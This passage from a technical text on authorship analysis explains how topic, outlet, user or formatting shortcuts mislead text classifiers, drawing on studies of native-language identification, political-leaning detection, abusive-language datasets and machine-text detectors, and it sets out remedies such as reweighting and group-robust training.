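Both accounts predict that people writing in the same situation will differ, so the useful evidence comes from following people between situations. Some of it favours register. In an early study that Wang describes, one writer's literary criticism looked unlike his crime fiction, while crime fiction by different writers looked alike. Classifiers trained on the classical Chinese of nine authors were near chance on the same authors' vernacular writing. Other evidence favours a personal component that persists across situations. The classifier for the 21 students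 usually identified the right one even in a genre missing from its training data, which would be impossible if the situation determined everything.

Wang also cites a test in which 18 people summarised the same text twice, a month apart. Each person's two summaries shared at least one string of seven to nine characters that appeared nowhere else. This fits Nini's idea of stored units, but a short string can recur by chance, and a person may have picked out the same detail both times.

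The debate affects whether a topic-free representation is a good goal. Suppose our film reviewer tells stories in reviews but not in recipes. An encoder that removes everything related to the subject or the situation would lose the storytelling, which might be what best separates this reviewer from others on the film site. An encoder that keeps it could fail to match the reviews to the recipes. Neither encoder is better in general, so it makes sense to keep whatever carries over from the known texts to the ones in question. Even then, a shared register does not prove a shared author. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that several of six frontier language models confused how formal a text was with who wrote it.

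### A decision procedure

The choice of encoder should start from the expected differences between the known texts and the texts to be judged.

1. Write down what will differ: the subject, the genre, the medium, the date, the language, or editing by another person or an AI system. Check too whether the candidates share a subject.
2. Decide whether topic is fair evidence, as it was for the model-railway account on a general forum.
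3. Pick a starting point from the table below.
4. Build a test with the same differences, using authors who are not in the training data, and choose the encoder by its score on that test. Include a topic-only baseline.
5. Use probes, altered texts and forced choices to explain a surprising score. They should not replace the test in step 4.

| Expected situation | Starting point | Test that decides |
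|---|---|---|
| Authors keep to different subjects | An encoder such as LUAR that is free to use topic | New texts on the usual subjects |
| All the candidates write about one subject | Training with same-topic negatives | Different-author pairs from one forum or conversation |
| Authors change subject within a genre | Same-topic negatives, plus positives on different topics if enough authors have them | Topics that are new for each author, or a swap of topics |
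| Authors change genre | Known texts in the new genre if any exist; otherwise positives and negatives chosen as in the row above | The same authors in the new genre |
| Nobody knows | Same-topic negatives, without requiring authors to change subject | Separate scores for familiar and new subjects |

For other differences, choosing better reference texts helps more than changing the encoder. Wang describes a study of six French novelists in which a verifier's average confidence in a correct match fell from 0.949 when the works were at most a year apart to 0.811 at fifteen years. In a German collection, F1 fell from 0.900 at one year to 0.690 at nine to ten. The obvious remedy is to use known texts from about the same date. The medium also matters. When 18 people typed new essays into a web browser, 12 of 15 common style measures differed from those in their earlier formal writing. If an AI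 assistant may have rewritten the questioned text, the test set should include texts rewritten by the same kind of assistant, since content may be most of what remains of the original.

Comparing an encoder that uses topic, such as LUAR, with one that suppresses it, such as CISR, can also show when topic may be affecting a result. Suppose an investigator compares a threatening letter about a neighbour's dog with emails from two suspects, one of whom often writes about dogs. If LUAR rates that suspect's emails as closer to the letter and CISR doesn't, the shared subject is a likely reason, and the investigator should look for other texts about dogs by both suspects before drawing a conclusion. Agreement between the encoders is weaker evidence than it seems, because both learned from Reddit comments and may share other errors.

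If an investigator can't test the score on texts that differ in the same ways as those in the case, its error rate for that case is unknown. The investigator can still use the score to decide which candidates to examine first, but shouldn't present it as evidence of who wrote the text.

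## The same error when the label is not an author

A topic shortcut can arise with any label that correlates with topic. If posts are labeled "Greek speaker" or "Swedish speaker" instead of by author, and the Greek speakers mention Athens more often, a classifier can lower its loss by using mentions of Athens to predict the label.

The reach of such a cue is easy to calculate. For each value s of the cue, find the label y that occurs with it most often, then add up the shares of the collection that those combinations make up:

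best accuracy from the cue alone = Σₛ max over y of p(y, s)

Suppose Greek and Swedish speakers each wrote half of the posts. A fifth of the posts name Greece, another fifth name Sweden, and the rest name neither. Speakers of the named country's language wrote nine in ten of the posts in each of the first two groups. A classifier that uses only the country names would then reach 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.30 = 66% accuracy, against 50% for guessing.

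In some of the cases below, the spurious cue is a news outlet, a single prolific user or a line break rather than a topic. An author's style is the evidence that authorship models should use, but it can be a shortcut when the label is something else.

### Native language

People who write in a second language often leave traces of their first, for example in their use of prepositions and articles. Native-language identification is the task of inferring the first language from such traces. In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) studied English Reddit posts by native speakers of ten European languages, including English. They trained a small recurrent network on about 260,000 posts from forums about Europe. The network identified the writer's first language correctly for 52.5% of new posts from those forums but only 25.7% of posts from unrelated forums, where guessing would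 score 10%.

The words most typical of each language's posts suggest why. The Finnish list starts with "finland", "finnish", "finns" and "helsinki", and also contains "sauna" and "nokia". Masking each language's top 20 words in the test posts lowered accuracy to 32.8% on the European forums and 21.0% on the others. Some of that loss may come from the masks themselves, which were absent from the training data.

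The posts had no topic labels, so Kumar and colleagues estimated topics from the words. They gave each word w a log-odds score lo(w, y) for each language y, which is high when the word is more common in posts by speakers of that language than in the others. A correction based on prior word frequencies keeps a few uses of a rare word from producing an extreme score. The scores then give a topic distribution for each post:

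p(y | post) ∝ Πᵢ σ(lo(wᵢ, y))

The function σ maps each score into the range from 0 to 1, and Π multiplies the results for all the words in the post. The full method also rescales the values to sum to 1 over the vocabulary. For example, suppose a place name scores 3 for Greek and −1 for Polish, which σ turns into 0.95 and 0.27. If these were the only two languages, a post with one such name would be 78% "Greek" in topic, and a post with two would be 93%.

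This method defines one topic per language and treats any word typical of that language's speakers as topical. The list for German speakers includes "also", and the one for Polish speakers includes "imho". These words look more like writing habits than subjects, so an encoder that hides these topics also has to hide some real evidence of the writer's native language.

Training then alternates between the encoder and an adversary:

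1. Train the encoder and the language classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze the encoder and train a topic predictor to recover each post's topic distribution from its vector.
3. Freeze the predictor. Train the encoder and classifier to name the language while pushing the predictor's output towards equal probabilities for all topics.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a new predictor each time. In step 3, use a randomly chosen predictor from all those trained so far.

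With only one predictor, the encoder seemed to lose the topic information in step 3, but the predictor recovered it accurately in the next round of step 2. The encoder had stored the information in a different form, much as in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments. A growing pool of predictors makes it harder for the encoder to keep the information this way.

The table gives percent accuracy on Reddit and on essays that speakers of 11 languages wrote for an English exam. Each essay answered one of eight prompts, and the researchers held out one prompt at a time.

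| Model | Essays, familiar prompts | Essays, new prompt | Reddit, European forums | Reddit, other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 62.0 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 25.7 |
| Function words, grammar and sentence length only | 55.3 | 50.9 | 21.2 | 18.5 |
| Gradient reversal | 12.7 | 13.6 | 22.5 | 15.7 |
| Alternating training, LDA topics | 59.1 | 50.1 | 46.2 | 21.9 |
| Alternating training, log-odds topics | 61.9 | 60.4 | 48.8 | 22.9 |

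On the essays, alternating training with log-odds topics gained about two points on new prompts and lost almost nothing on familiar ones. On Reddit, no method beat the plain classifier, even on the unrelated forums. One likely reason is that country names help there too, because Swedes sometimes mention Sweden wherever they post. With the top 20 words hidden in the test posts, the adversarial model scored 21.6% on the unrelated forums and the plain one 21.0%. Adversarial training therefore made the encoder rely less on giveaway words but taught it little more about style. The encoder still used those words, since hiding them lowered the adversarial model's score on the European forums by ten points.

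These networks had no pretraining, so their accuracies are weak evidence about current models. However, Kumar and colleagues describe a 2018 study of the same Reddit collection in which the accuracy of a much simpler classifier also fell between forums, from 69% to 36%.

### Political leaning

Balancing topics across labels does not remove every shortcut. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, collected 34,737 articles from AllSides, a website that shows left, centre and right coverage of the same story side by side and rates the leaning of individual articles. The collection covers 109 topics, and the common ones include articles of every leaning. But only 3.1% of the articles have a different leaning from their outlet's, so a model that recognised the outlet and predicted its usual leaning would be right about 97% of the time.

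BERT picked the right outlet out of 73 for 80.1% of the articles, even after the researchers removed the names of authors and outlets.

Baly and colleagues measured the effect by testing models on the same 1,200 articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets, after training them on one of two sets. BERT's accuracy was 79.8% when the training set included other articles from those outlets and 36.8% when it did not, which is worse than always answering with the most common leaning (41.7%). An older recurrent network's accuracy fell less, from 66.2% to 32.3%. Baly and colleagues also cite a 2019 study of propaganda detection in which models with more powerful representations lost more accuracy on unseen sources.

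They tried three remedies, all tested with the 12 outlets held out:

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BERT | 36.8 |
| BERT with an adversary that predicts the outlet | 46.2 |
| BERT pretrained on triplets | 51.4 |
| Descriptions of the outlet's Twitter followers, without the article | 62.7 |
| Follower descriptions and BERT pretrained on triplets | 72.0 |

The adversary works by gradient reversal. The triplets follow the same logic as hard pairs in authorship training. All three articles in a triplet cover the same topic. The positive shares the anchor's leaning but comes from another outlet, while the negative comes from the anchor's outlet but has a different leaning.

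Such negatives are scarce because two articles from one outlet can differ in leaning only if at least one departs from the outlet's usual leaning, and the whole collection has just 1,080 articles that do. The researchers built 35,017 triplets, so each one must appear in more than 30 triplets on average. These articles are the counterpart of authors who write about several topics. After pretraining BERT, the researchers also trained it in the ordinary way on the leaning labels, which made the outlet shortcut available again.

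The follower descriptions are a different kind of remedy because they put information about the outlet back in. This is reasonable if the user wants the best guess at the leaning of an article from a known website, much as a favourite subject can be fair evidence of authorship. But the descriptions are the same for every article from an outlet, so by themselves they can't identify a right-leaning column in a left-leaning paper. The 72.0% therefore doesn't measure how well the model detects leaning in an article's wording.

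All of these scores depend on 12 outlets, each worth 8.3 points, and the researchers trained each model once. The five-point difference between triplets and the adversary is smaller than one outlet's share, but the 43-point fall is too large to explain that way.

More data labelled by outlet may not help. The organisers of a 2019 competition on detecting extremely partisan news supplied 754,000 articles labelled by outlet and 1,273 that people had labelled individually. According to Baly and colleagues, the top systems did best when they ignored the articles labelled by outlet.

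### Abusive language

Waseem and Hovy's widely used 2016 dataset labels about 16,000 tweets as sexist, racist or neither. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), Arango, Pérez and Poblete recovered the 14,949 tweets still online and looked up who had posted them. Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets. One wrote 44% of the sexist tweets, and the other wrote 96% of the racist tweets.

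A classifier that only recognised these two people, labelling one's tweets "sexist", the other's "racist" and everyone else's "neither", would miss 56% of the sexist tweets and 4% of the racist ones. Those classes make up about 20% and 12% of the collection, so it would mislabel about 12% of all tweets. Arango and colleagues put its F1 at 87%, although it only identifies authors. The best published systems had reported F1 scores of about 93%.

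Arango and colleagues reran two of those systems. Both had errors that let information from the test tweets into training, and correcting them lowered the average F1 from 93.1 to 73.1 for one system and from 94.5 to 79.6 for the other. When they also made sure that no user appeared in both training and test data, and merged the two hateful labels into one, the scores fell to 43.9 and 34.9.

Part of this last drop has another cause, the lack of variety in the racist tweets used for training. Each split kept at least 85% of each label's tweets for training, so the person who wrote nearly all the racist tweets was always in the training set. The systems had to learn to recognise racism from essentially one person's tweets and then detect it in other people's. Even a system that ignored who was writing would struggle to do this.

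Abuse labels are also correlated with topic in the same collection. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, listed the words most strongly associated with abuse. In a Twitter collection drawn almost at random, they were nearly all insults and swear words. In Waseem and Hovy's, they included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because the search terms had turned up many sexist remarks about women as football commentators. Wiegand and colleagues then trained a classifier on that collection and tested it on 500 other tweets containing "football" or "sport". It labelled 70% of them abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were.

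Tests on other collections gave similar evidence. The classifier's F1 fell from 80.5 on Waseem and Hovy's own tweets to between 53.0 and 61.7 on five other collections. Classifiers trained on two collections closer to random samples, one from Wikipedia and one from Twitter, lost less than four points when each was tested on the other's collection. Those two collections also contain more open insults, which mean the same thing everywhere, so better sampling may not fully explain the smaller drop.

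Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, noticed that this comparison was confounded because the differently sampled collections also came from different websites. They drew samples of 20,000 posts from each of two large collections, some at random and some by searching for contentious topics. A classifier detected abuse less well in the topic-based samples than in the random ones, with an F1 on abusive posts of 52.0 against 65.6 in one collection and 28.9 against 33.7 in the other. Averaged over both labels, the gaps were about 7 and 3 points, while the collections that Wiegand and colleagues compared differed by up to 18. The replication supports the direction of the sampling effect but indicates that the website accounts for more of its size. It did not repeat the football test or look at authors.

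Arango and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by limiting each user to 250 tweets per label and adding hateful tweets from a second collection. They tested the two systems on a third collection, released in 2019, in which 42% of tweets are hateful. The F1 for hateful tweets rose from about 21 to 52.8 for one system and 62.3 for the other, although the new training set was half as large.

This looks better than it is, because labeling every tweet hateful would score 59.2. The repaired systems label far more tweets hateful, and for one of them only 44.8% of those tweets actually are. The F1 averaged over both labels is more informative. It rose from 47.5 to 51.6 and from 47.2 to 54.1, while tossing a coin would score about 50. Better balance among users helped a little but did not produce a detector that worked on new data.

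### Machine-written text

Developers of detectors for machine-written text can balance the human and machine labels almost perfectly across subjects, because they can ask a language model to write about the same subject as each human text. The detectors still fail on new subjects. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used MAGE, a collection of human and machine texts from ten domains, such as restaurant reviews, short stories and scientific writing. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on nine domains and tested it on the tenth, holding out each domain in turn. The same 27 language models wrote the machine texts throughout.

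The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a machine text scores higher than a human one. It also gives the share of machine texts caught when the cut-off falsely flags 1% of human texts.

| Test | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar domains | 0.982 | 80.1% |
| New domain | 0.934 | 58.8% |
| New domain, after adapting to ten labelled texts of each kind | 0.938 | 62.5% |
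| New domain, original and adapted detectors combined | 0.947 | 69.0% |

The averages hide a wide range. The original detector caught 86.6% of machine texts in an online debate forum but 27.4% in news summaries.

The failure is worse in practice than these figures show. The detector gave 60.4% of human texts from new domains a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. Its AUC stayed high because most machine texts scored higher still. If every human text scored 0.97 and every machine text 0.99, the ranking would be perfect, but a cut-off of 0.5 would label every human text as machine-written. Keeping false alarms at 1% means finding a new cut-off for each domain, which requires many texts from that domain known to be human-written.

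One possible explanation is that the detector learns what human writing looks like in its nine training domains and treats anything unfamiliar as machine-written. If so, the problem is that the cues it learned hold only for some topics, not that topic predicts the label.

A second study supports this distinction. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) paired every human text with a machine-written one on the same subject and removed formatting that might reveal the label. The texts were abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions, and the machine-written ones were generated with seven language models and six prompting methods. Accuracy was nearly perfect within a domain but as low as 57% for detectors trained on abstracts and tested on news, where guessing would score 50%. Topic could not have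 predicted the label in training, so balancing topics is not enough to make a detector work on new topics. Xia and colleagues looked for the cause among 80 linguistic features, but none correlated significantly with the loss of accuracy between domains after correction for multiple testing.

In other collections, the shortcut is formatting rather than language. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten sets of scientific texts. In three sets of abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, the human texts kept their original line breaks, while the machine texts were mostly single blocks. In one set, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2% of the machine ones. A simple classifier that used 27 surface measures, such as punctuation and line breaks, reached an F1 between 0.951 and 0.997 on these three sets.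 The best of three real detectors reached 0.868.

To test whether existing detectors use the cue, Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed the line breaks and spacing of machine-written abstracts to match the human ones, without changing any words. As a placebo, they made the same kind of edit in the machine style. For one public detector, the human formatting reversed 42% to 58% of correct decisions beyond what the placebo reversed. In a collection where the machine texts, not the human ones, had the line breaks, the effect was in the opposite direction, as expected if formatting is the cause. A third detector, trained against a paraphraser, showed almost no average change in its scores on the arXiv abstracts.

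### Balancing the groups

Authorship collections can have very many labels. Wang mentions a 2012 study with 100,000 blog authors. With ten topics, that makes a million combinations of author and topic, nearly all of them empty. An abuse detector has two labels, so the same ten topics give 20 combinations. Each may contain hundreds of texts, which makes it possible to balance the groups directly.

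The simplest way is to discard texts until every label has the same mix of topics. Reweighting keeps them all and multiplies each text's loss by

weight = p(label) × p(topic) / p(label, topic)

Suppose a collection has 1,000 tweets, of which 100 are about sport, and 90 of those are abusive. Of the other 900, 210 are abusive. Abusive tweets make up 30% of the collection, so an abusive sport tweet gets a weight of 0.3 × 0.1 / 0.09 = 0.33 and a harmless one gets 0.7 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 7. After weighting, abusive tweets make up 30% of the total weight of the sport tweets, the same as for the other tweets, and the word "football" no longer predicts the label. But the ten harmless sport tweets now count as 70, so any peculiarity they share becomes important. If the collection had no harmless sport tweets, weighting could not make up for their absence.

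Group-robust training chooses the weights during training. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

minimise over the model's weights: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

The program keeps a weight for each group. After each batch, it multiplies that weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η sets how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 2.0, then with η = 0.5 their weights become 0.28 and 0.72. A model that relies on a topic shortcut has a high loss on the texts that contradict it, so training concentrates on those texts.

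The method fails if a large network memorises its training texts, because every group's loss then falls to nearly zero and reweighting the groups has almost no effect. Sagawa and colleagues had to add stronger regularisation, meaning a penalty on large network parameters, or stop training early. With those changes, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across one language task and two image tasks.

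Group-robust training needs a group label for every training text, though not for the texts the model later judges. The news outlet, exam prompt or forum is usually recorded, but the user's identity often isn't. The organisers of the 2019 competition on hate speech declined to give Arango and colleagues user identities, citing privacy and arguing that detection should concern language rather than users. Without group labels, researchers can estimate topics from the words, as Kumar and colleagues did. *Just Train Twice* (2021) instead trains an ordinary model, then trains a second one with extra weight on the texts the first got wrong, which tend to contradict the shortcut. This method still needs group labels for a small validation set, to choose the settings.

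Even with perfect labels, the method has two limits. An empty group has no loss to minimise, so the method cannot be used for most outlets in the political collection or for authors with a single topic. It also protects only against changes in the proportions of the groups it trained on, so it gives no guarantee for a new outlet or subject.

### Checks that carry over

Several checks from authorship work without modification, although the thing to hold out may be a person or an outlet instead of a topic.

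1. Calculate the best accuracy that each recorded cue could give by itself, including the user, the outlet, the forum and the text's formatting. A topic-only baseline does the same for subjects that nobody has recorded.
2. Hold out whole users, outlets or subjects, and use the same test texts for both versions of the split, as Baly and colleagues did.
3. List the words most typical of each label. If harmless ones such as "football" appear, run the classifier on ordinary texts that contain them and count the false alarms.
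4. Change the suspected cue in the test texts and leave everything else alone. Include a placebo edit, because any unusual edit can disturb a classifier.
5. Report errors separately for each label at the cut-off that the system will actually use. An AUC can stay above 0.9 while the detector accuses most of the innocent.

Linear probes on frozen vectors can also be used when the label is not an author, though, as with authors, topic information that a probe can recover may not affect the classifier's answers. Swapping topics between labels is easier than swapping them between authors, because it requires only two labels and two topics with enough texts in all four combinations.
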